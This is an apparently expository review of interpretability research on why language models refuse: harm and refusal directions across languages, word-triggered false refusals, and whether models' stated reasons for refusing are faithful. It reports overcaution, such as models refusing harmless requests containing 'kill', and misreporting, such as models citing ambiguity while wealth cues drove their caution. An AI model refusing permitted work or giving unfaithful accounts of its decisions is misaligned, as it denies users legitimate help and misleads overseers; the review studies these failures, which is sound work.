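Models that refuse in one language and comply in another provide separate evidence. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the main Indian languages, and calculated a harm direction for each of six languages. In the middle of the network, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English one, where 1 means identical directions. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right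 angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of 0.10 or less, and was largest in the last layers.

A model's harm direction can influence refusal even when it is at right angles to the refusal direction. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, its influence on refusal faded within about two layers. When they added it at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm signal therefore influences refusal through later computation, which comparing the two directions by cosine alone would have missed. The every-step result comes from one model that reasons in writing before it answers, so it may not hold for models that answer at once.

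*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) covers three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harm direction learned from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, mostly with an AUC above 0.85, but harmful requests scored lower along that direction in the rare languages than in the common ones.

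A model can fail to refuse harmful requests if their harm scores are too low, even when the scores perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 5. In English, harmful requests score from 6 to 9 and harmless ones from 0 to 3. In Yoruba, harmful requests score from 3 to 4.5 and harmless ones from −2 to 1. The AUC is 1.0 in both languages because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one in the same language, but the model refuses none of the Yoruba requests. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the harm direction in rare languages to get the most refusals, and some harmful requests still got an answer.

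"Action failures, not representation failures" is slightly too simple, because a weaker harm signal is itself a difference in representation. Kompella and Mahajan also found that the harm direction was longer in English (37.4) than in the Indian languages (22–25). Aziz and colleagues measured their direction at the last token of the prompt, using languages in which models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so it may partly be a refusal direction. Even so, both studies make it unlikely that the models simply fail to detect harm in these languages. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method, also called HARC, that is meant to close this kind of gap by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

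### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

A chatbot may also refuse because a request is incomplete or asks for something the chatbot can't do, such as tasting a soup. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over hate speech, crime, missing information and impossible requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, though several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to each other than to the rest.

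These similarities are hard to interpret exactly. Each direction is the average activation on 32 prompts that call for a refusal minus the average on 32 harmless ones. Samples this small add noise, which lowers the similarity. The choice of baseline also affects a direction, as it does a heatmap. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from each tends to raise the similarity.

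The directions differed much less in their effects. Adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The style of the refusal varied with the direction, and the model might cite a policy, ask for missing details or change the subject. SAE features fitted both findings, since the kinds of refusal shared a core of features and each also had some of its own. Joad and colleagues saw similar trade-offs at lower strengths too, which matters because at high strengths the model refuses nearly every request, making any two directions look equivalent.

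The evidence for a single direction is therefore compatible with several mechanisms that lead to the same behaviour. The refusal direction can be strongly active when the model has detected no danger, which matters when explaining the refusal about the frozen program. The safety direction also didn't account for all the refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

### What the decision to refuse depends on

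*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which information in a model's activations changes whether it refuses. The main experiment used OLMo-3, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and 42 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had similar wording but differed in harm. For example, one might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly.

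The experiment copied activations from one request in a pair into the other, at the point just before the model starts to answer. It then measured two outputs. One was how far the activations moved along the refusal direction. The other was how far they moved along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap but copied only the part of the activations that lay along $k$ "moral directions", which came from texts about right and wrong, and calculated

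$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

for each output.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions reproduced more of the effect on moral judgment, but after three directions it reproduced no more of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and all 16 moral directions together did no better. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and only slightly on the model's broader moral knowledge.

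If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect on refusal, about two-thirds of that effect depends on something else that differs between the paired requests. It might be the topic, the wording or a kind of harm that one direction doesn't capture. "Refusal depends on harm" is therefore a fair description of only the smaller part of the effect, which Reblitz-Richardson identified.

The comparison between the two outputs is also less certain than it appears in the table. With only 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the estimated gap ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The moral directions came from texts about right and wrong, so it isn't surprising that they matter more for moral judgment than for refusal. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests. The experiment therefore measures movement along an internal direction in a model that seldom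 refuses, rather than actual refusals.

Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, in that its refusals seem to depend on broad moral information. In the same kind of test, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B was in between, with 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether its refusals depend less on moral information than its judgments do. The only evidence for a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a correlation. Its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to other moral content.

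The results for Llama also depended on the layer at which the swap took place. At layer 16, copying activations from a harmful request into a harmless one moved the model towards refusal, but the reverse swap had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson explains that Llama's decision was already fixed by that layer. Someone who tested only the reverse swap at layer 16 would wrongly conclude that harm doesn't affect Llama's refusals.

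This is one of the few experiments to measure two judgments with the same swaps, but neither is about usefulness. A model can disapprove of an action and still give a very useful answer about it, for instance when a novelist asks how a forger might work.

### Why the first word is a poor target

Attribution explains a single number. The robot's risk critic outputs one, but a refusal is a whole passage of text. The usual shortcut is to explain only the first word. Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", and helpful answers with "Here", so a researcher can attribute the difference between the two words' probabilities to the model's features.

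When Yeo and colleagues applied this method to all the SAE features, it often picked out irrelevant ones. The scores depended entirely on the two chosen words, and a feature can make "I" more likely for reasons unrelated to refusing. For example, a feature for giving personal advice could get a high score as a "refusal feature" because an answer to "What should I cook tonight?" might begin with "I'd suggest pasta".

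Yeo and colleagues first selected the few features in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, then used attribution to rank them by their effect on the first word. They tested the chosen features by changing their strength and classifying the whole response, up to 256 tokens. The combined method found features that affected refusal more than those found by attribution alone. Choosing features by similarity alone worked for Llama but not for Gemma.

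The narrower search would miss a harm feature that influences refusal but lies far from the refusal direction, such as Sarvam's harm direction, which is at right angles to it. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how good the refusal direction is. They also used SAEs trained on versions of the models from before chat training, and these SAEs may lack some relevant features.

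Longer openings are a better target than one word, but still imperfect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of the opening "I can't" in a small Llama model. This opening covered about 88% of the refusals in its labelled data, but using its probability to tell refused requests from answered ones gave an AUC of only 0.764. This means the answered request would have the higher "refusal" score in about a quarter of comparisons. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares a set of refusing words, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", with a set of complying words, such as "Sure" and "Here". It repeats the calculation with 16 pairs of random word sets as controls. If a part of the network raises refusing words no more than random ones, it probably has a large output in general and no special role in refusal. The refusing set still contains "I", so this method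 doesn't fully avoid the pasta problem.

A response can open like a refusal and still go on to give an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know. In one experiment, Kazei pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal just before it answered 30 questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. With a strong push, all 30 responses opened like refusals, typically with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Only 30% of them were refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. An attribution for the first word would therefore have wrongly explained most of the responses, even though it would have correctly explained how they all opened.

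Attribution methods can also give different results for the same refusing word. Kompella and Mahajan ran two of them on a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they split the word's score into direct contributions, the attention layers seemed to contribute almost nothing. Gradients, which also capture effects that pass through later layers, showed one attention layer pushing against refusal (−10.2) as strongly as another part of the network pushed for it (+10.2). As in the reward models, a component with a small direct contribution could still have a large effect.

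### Words that trigger false refusals

For the user with the frozen program, the most helpful explanation may be that the word "kill" triggered the refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured such effects and traced them to how developers write safety training data.

Kim and Kim trained copies of the same language models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. Most refusals in the training data combined a standard statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. One copy of each model learned from refusals with both parts, and another learned from the rationales alone. Kim and Kim then tested the copies on harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon.

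With both components, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of these requests in XSTest and 41% in a similar test called OKTest. With rationales alone, it answered 71% and 60%. Both copies answered 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. In another, the copy with both components answered 2% and the copy with rationales alone answered 6%, so the improvement may have come with a small increase in answers to harmful requests.

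To find out which words mattered, Kim and Kim replaced one word at a time with a blank and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. They then looked at which kind of word changed it most in each request.

| Training and test | Requests | Risky word | Word with little meaning | Meaningful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale, XSTest | 79 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
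| Statement and rationale, OKTest | 74 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Rationale only, XSTest | 79 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Rationale only, OKTest | 74 | 1% | 1% | 97% |

The contrast is very large, and three different kinds of blank gave nearly identical trends. However, the categories come from manual inspection, and Kim and Kim measured uncertainty by the entropy of the first word's probabilities, which can show how sensitive the model is to a word but not whether the word pushes it towards refusing. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of opening with "I'm" and a 10% chance of opening with "To". The entropy is 0.33. If removing the word "kill" reverses the two chances, the entropy is still 0.33, so "kill" gets an attribution of zero even though it decided the outcome. The log-odds of "I'm" against "To" would show the reversal, falling from 2.2 to −2.2.

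A further experiment matters more because it changed the training data and measured real refusals. Kim and Kim chose five risky words and added the standard refusal statement only to the training examples that contained one of them, about 51 of the 256. They then tested the model on 50 harmless requests for each word. When they chose "shoot", the model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" requests, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. How often it answered requests with "drug", "kill" and "steal" changed little.

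The effect was clearer for some words than for others. For "kill", the figure fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three requests. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement accompanied any of the other four words. Most of the change for "money" therefore didn't come from pairing that word with a refusal.

A fixed opening in the safety examples seems to be enough for the model to learn a shortcut from alarming words to refusal, even when the opening contains no refusing language. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%, which also suggests that repetition is part of the problem.

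*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly each word in a vocabulary triggers refusal, using a direction built from matched harmful and neutral words. This could tell developers which words to test first. But a word's score doesn't account for the words around it, so the score for "kill" can't explain a refusal about a frozen program. Text length seems to matter little, at least in requests to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the texts wrongly refused in this setting were about as long as the rest.

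When the word "kill" triggers a refusal, it may do so by raising the model's harm signal, or it may bypass that signal, which stays low. Developers could distinguish these cases by measuring the harmfulness direction for the same request worded with "kill" and with "stop". If the harm signal is high only with "kill", they need to improve the harm predictor. If it is low both times, the fault is in whatever turns words into refusals.

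### The counterpart for usefulness

There is very little work on the matching questions about why a model answers, namely whether its activations indicated that an answer would be useful and whether the decision to answer depended on this. The closest studies are about whether an answer will be correct, which is only one part of being useful.

Kazei's study is the more direct comparison because it applied the same tools to refusals and to correctness. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused the other 147. Kazei trained probes on the activations just before each answer and compared them with the best predictions from the question's text alone. This control is important because the text can show that a question is difficult, for example when it asks about a recent event. The probe for telling refusals from wrong answers beat the text-based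 predictions by 7.4 percentage points, while the probe for correct answers beat them by only 2.4.

A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features showed a similar difference. One feature was active before every refusal and before 49% of the wrong answers, and strengthening it made all 30 test answers begin like refusals. The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and the features most associated with them represented topics and phrasing. Shifting the model's activations along the direction for correctness had no consistent effect either.

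Kazei suggests a reason for this asymmetry. A model can always produce the opening of a refusal, so one direction is enough to trigger it, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, which no general direction can supply. Correctness depends on the world as well as the model, and a model that is confidently wrong may contain no sign of the error. If this is right, the asymmetry comes from comparing an action with an outcome, not from comparing harm with usefulness. It would be fairer to compare the decision to refuse with the decision to answer, or an answer's estimated harm with its estimated usefulness.

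Kazei's failure to find the feature is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because the search covered a single SAE, which captured only about half of the variation in these activations and came from the version of the model before chat training. Results differed between models. On the PopQA question set, the probe for correct answers beat the text by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 in Qwen. For refusals on PopQA and a second set, the margin in Llama was 18–25 points, so its activations contained about as much extra information about correctness as about refusing. Kazei links this to Llama's training, which included teaching it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

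Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to the robot's reward critic. They defined the value of a partly written answer $s_t$ as

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid s_t\right],$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a critic's estimate with a single reward at the end. They trained a small network to predict it from a language model's activations and then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs, which they call value neurons.

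Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero cut a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Doing the same to random neurons gave an accuracy of 77.0%. Removing the value neurons had little effect on two tests of factual recall, raising accuracy by 3.6 points on one and lowering it by 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons relate specifically to reward.

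A simpler interpretation is that the neurons are important for reasoning. Disconnecting the delivery robot's camera would ruin its driving and its reward estimates, but the camera isn't a reward critic. To show that the model uses an estimate of value, researchers would have to change the estimate while leaving the reasoning intact, then see whether the model gives up, checks its work or tries another method. Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary and note that some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

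Neither study included harmful requests or measured how helpful people found the answers. Their models, data and methods also differ from those in the studies of harm, which makes the results hard to compare. A better test could reuse the paired requests from the OLMo-3 experiment and add pairs in which both requests are harmless but the model can give a useful answer to only one. One request might ask how to kill a process on a common operating system, and the other might ask the same about a system that doesn't exist. Copying activations between the two requests in each pair would show whether an expected lack of usefulness can itself lead to a refusal. The refusals of impossible requests that Joad and colleagues studied suggest that it can. If so, some refusals would be judgments about usefulness that people mistake for judgments about harm.

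## Checking the reasons a model gives for refusing

When a chatbot refuses a request, it often gives a reason, such as that the answer could help somebody break the law. This self-explanation is easy to get, because the user needs no attribution tool or access to the model's activations. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, so it may sound sensible but have little to do with the refusal.

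### What refusals say

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models from six developers. The models fully or partly complied with 21% of requests and declined 77%, and a safety filter blocked the other 2%. A language model then classified the reasons the models gave for refusing, and its labels matched those of human coders in 72 of 77 test cases.

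| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules don't allow it | 6% |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

Ethical reasons are the easiest to test if they refer to something in the request, such as a weapon or a victim. "My guidelines don't allow this" is harder to test because it doesn't identify which part of the request broke the guidelines. A refusal without a reason can't mislead users about its cause, but it leaves the refusal unexplained.

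Models may learn to give reasons for refusing simply because their training data contains them. In the safety dataset used in *Refuse without Refusal*, most refusals opened with a refusal statement and then gave their rationale. A model that copies this pattern refuses before it writes its reason. The reason could still be accurate if the model had worked it out internally before refusing, but the response would look the same if it hadn't.

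In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. That result concerns people's perceptions, so a false but convincing explanation might improve them just as much.

### Removing the cited feature

The first check is whether the request contains what the model cites as its reason for refusing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that when models in a question-answering task ruled out a possible answer on the grounds that its description lacked a specific fact, the description contained that fact about 32% of the time.

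If the cited feature is present, researchers can remove it, keep the rest of the request the same, and see whether the refusal goes away. The effect of the feature is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{original request}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{request without the feature}).$$

Suppose one user asks a chatbot how to open the padlock on a neighbour's shed without the key. The chatbot refuses because the shed belongs to somebody else. Another user asks how to kill a colleague's process on a shared server, and the chatbot refuses because this would interfere with the colleague's work. Researchers send each version 20 times, with these invented results:

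| Request | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Open the padlock on my neighbour's shed | 19 |
| Open the padlock on my own shed | 2 |
| Kill my colleague's process | 19 |
| Kill my own process | 18 |
| Stop my colleague's process | 1 |

For the shed, the cited feature has an effect of 0.85, so the stated reason passes the test. For the server, the colleague's ownership has an effect of only 0.05, while the word "kill" has an effect of 0.90. The chatbot's objection was reasonable, but it would have refused even if the colleague hadn't owned the server. We would need tools for studying activations to find out whether "kill" raised the model's internal harm signal or bypassed it.

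Repeating each request matters because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that a single run shouldn't count as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

The test can also reject a true reason. If the first user had added "I want to take his lawnmower", the chatbot might still refuse because of the theft when the prompt is changed to make the shed the user's own. Either feature would be enough for a refusal, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. Researchers can detect this by removing the features separately and then together.

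*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) documents a case of a misleading reason in models from 2024. In a question about two volunteers at a bake sale, a low-income man was asking for help with measurements and a rich man was checking the oven, and the model had to say who was "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always chose "undetermined". The GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous.

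When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. His actions were just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't fully explain why the models had declined to choose. The information about wealth probably triggered caution learned in safety training, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. Claude still chose "undetermined", so wealth doesn't seem to have driven its answer.

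Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested several kinds of self-explanation by checking them against the model's later answers. Faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a model's explanations for refusing are faithful.

### When the refusal never changes

The removal test reveals little if the chatbot refuses no matter what researchers remove. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Introspective Coupling*, a paper on training models to explain themselves. They trained models on questions about whether and how a response would change without a particular part of the input, and got the correct answers by running the model with and without that part. In the refusal experiment, the part was a system prompt (background instructions that come before the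 user's request) describing the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher.

Guo and colleagues warn that safety training tends to make models refuse almost every adversarial prompt (one written to provoke a harmful answer). The correct explanation is then almost always "would not change", and a model can learn to repeat that answer without learning anything about its own behaviour. They reduced this problem by mixing 14,624 harmless requests with 8,812 harmful ones. But changing the system prompt so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the model never learned to predict this outcome.

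Ordinary answers are easier to test than refusals because they can change in many ways, while a refusal usually either stays or goes away. If a user removes the word "vegetarian" from a request for a recipe, the chatbot still answers but may suggest chicken. The difficulty comes from behaviour that doesn't vary, so it can also arise with harmless requests. If a chatbot answers every request for a recipe, removing parts of the request can't show why it decided to answer.

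Suppose researchers run 100 removal tests, and the chatbot still refuses in 98 of them. They then compare two models that predict the results:

| Predictions | Overall accuracy | Correct on 98 unchanged refusals | Correct on 2 changed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 98% | 98 | 0 |
| Finds both changes but raises 5 false alarms | 95% | 93 | 2 |

The first model has the higher accuracy, but its predictions give no evidence that it can identify what the refusals depend on. As with rare collisions, it is better to score the two outcomes separately, which Guo and colleagues do. Averaging the two success rates gives 50% for the first model and 97% for the second. Two changed cases are far too few, since one mistake would halve the score on them. At this rate, researchers would need about 2,500 tests to collect 50 changes, so they should start with borderline requests.

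Scores based on correlation have a similar weakness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that these scores depend on how strongly a particular test's edits affect the answers, and it proposes F-AUROC, a measure that removes the distortion caused by imbalanced edits.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) shows that a model's overall accuracy at predicting its own refusals can hide differences between types of request. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. Llama 3.1 405B was right 80.0% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 98.9% on requests it consistently refused and 68.7% on those it consistently answered, because it predicted refusal too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both (96.5% and 98.8%), but its accuracy fell to about 78% when its behaviour varied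 with the wording.

Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But this finding was nearly inevitable because most requests appeared in three wordings, so their refusal rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Guo and colleagues' main result is more encouraging. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. The behaviour still shifted somewhat, so the training explanations were no longer always correct. In the refusal experiment, where the system prompts varied, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When the two behaviours had different correct explanations, the model gave the one for its current behaviour 63% of the time.

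This suggests the model had learned something about itself, since copying the training data would have favoured its original behaviour. But 63% is modest, and two experiments on models' tendency to agree with or flatter users produced higher figures (79% and 82%). Without the penalty on changed behaviour, the explanations matched the original behaviour better.

### Training rules and refusals to agree

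A model can also state a general rule, which researchers can check against many requests. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their rules on 45 kinds of harm and compared the rules with the models' behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek, for example, stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytising, but wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. For 13 of the 45 kinds of harm, o4-mini either gave rules too vague to test or declined to give any.

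These scores partly measure how often a model refuses. All the violations came from a set of harmful requests for which every type of rule predicted a refusal, so a model could look consistent by refusing nearly everything. o4-mini refused 94% of these requests in their original wording, and the other models refused 56–67%. Mittal also acknowledges that the questions may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would.

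In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their stated rules and behaviour agree. The model first states how it handles a category of requests, such as those that try to elicit hate speech. In a separate conversation, it responds to a request from that category. Several language-model judges then score whether the response fits the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards agreement. The training can change the rules to fit the behaviour (*explanation training*) or the reverse (*behaviour training*).

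To test each rule, another language model used it to write one request that Llama-3.1-8B should refuse and one that it should answer. Explanation training raised the share of predicted refusals that were correct from 36% to 92%, while the model answered 99% of the requests it was predicted to answer. Behaviour training raised the first figure only to 62%, but it also cut the model's failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. However, it increased false refusals from 1% to 10% on a set of ordinary, non-toxic requests.

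Before training, the model answered nearly two-thirds of the requests that it should have refused under its own rules. If a model answered every request, every prediction that it would refuse would be wrong and every prediction that it would answer would be right, whatever its rules were. The low starting figure for refusals therefore doesn't show that the model was worse at explaining refusals than helpful answers. Explanation training is still informative because it improved the predictions while a penalty limited changes in the model's behaviour.

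A model can also easily be consistent in useless ways, such as by refusing everything and saying so, or by stating a rule as vague as "be safe". Pres and colleagues used detailed questions to discourage vague rules and, in behaviour training, penalised refusals that the rule didn't call for. They had more trouble with Qwen3-8B, which refused so rarely that its refusals gave little information about where its limits were.

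A rule may predict refusals well without describing their cause. If a chatbot refuses every request containing the word "kill", the rule "I refuse requests about violence" will predict many of its refusals correctly. Asking it how to kill a computer process would show the difference, because it would refuse even though the request isn't about violence.

### Evidence from other self-explanations

Rastogi's main experiment added missing information instead of removing a cited feature. Models chose among possible answers to a factual question, such as several films, and named one they had ruled out. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its description didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model chose that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

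The overall results were mixed. In the first set of three models, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option in 25 cases where the unrelated sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. The two edits had the same result in nearly 350 other cases. A second set of three models showed no clear difference (10 cases against 6). With six possible answers instead of four, an unrelated sentence was more likely to change the choice if Rastogi added it to the description of the ruled-out answer than if he added it to that of an answer the model hadn't mentioned.

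A removal test on refusals therefore needs a control, such as changing the colour of the neighbour's shed. It also needs a reliable way to read the responses. Rastogi's first program misread 17.1% of the responses it was checked on, recording the model as having chosen an option it had just rejected. These errors would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four. A program that counts refusals by looking for phrases like "I can't" could make similar mistakes.

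A model's self-report can change with the context even if the situation stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their "strain" from 1 to 7 at each step. One tool did nothing, but it was described as clearing strain and restoring a neutral state. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had less effect.

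Szeider's experiment tested reports about a model's state, not reasons for refusing, and it didn't reword refused requests, but it suggests a further check. Researchers could add text, such as a paragraph about privacy, that makes one reason sound more natural without giving the model new grounds to refuse. If the model starts citing privacy but refuses as often as before, the new reason probably came from the added text.

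The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation of one answer helps another model predict the answer to a similar question. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Their score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

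where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the accuracy of the predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 0.06 of a possible 0.20, for a score of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't easily guess.

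However, 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

None of these tasks involved refusals, and Mayne and colleagues balanced the correct answers among the similar questions they used. The score would be erratic if a model's decision to refuse hardly ever changed from one similar question to the next. If predictors are already right in 98 of 100 cases, getting one of the other two right raises the score by 50 percentage points.

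### Reasons for refusing and reasons for helping

No published study seems to have run the removal test on both a model's reasons for refusing and its reasons for helping. Pres and colleagues tested predictions of both outcomes, but those predictions were based on general rules rather than on the reasons for individual decisions.

Matton and colleagues used the same method on the bias questions, where models often declined to choose, and on medical questions, where models gave a substantive answer. They measured how closely each piece of information's effect on the answer matched how often the explanations mentioned it. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.56 on the bias questions and 0.34 on the medical ones, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. "Undetermined" is also often the right answer to an ambiguous question, so choosing it isn't the same as refusing to help.

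A direct comparison could use requests that the chatbot sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Suppose it tells a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller and says it answered because the user is a nurse. Researchers would remove the job title and see whether the chatbot still answers, just as they would remove the neighbour from the request about the shed. Both groups of tests should contain about the same number of changed outcomes.

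Chatbots rarely give a reason for helping unless asked, so the researchers would have to ask for one, and they should ask for reasons for refusing in the same way. In Rastogi's pilot test, asking raised the share of cases with a specific reason from 20.8% to 72.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites other work in which asking for an explanation made a model perform worse.

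The researchers should also classify each reason by its content, regardless of whether the chatbot helped or refused. The nurse's job title concerns harm even though the chatbot helped, because it is a reason to think the answer is safe to give. Similarly, the reasons for some refusals concern usefulness.
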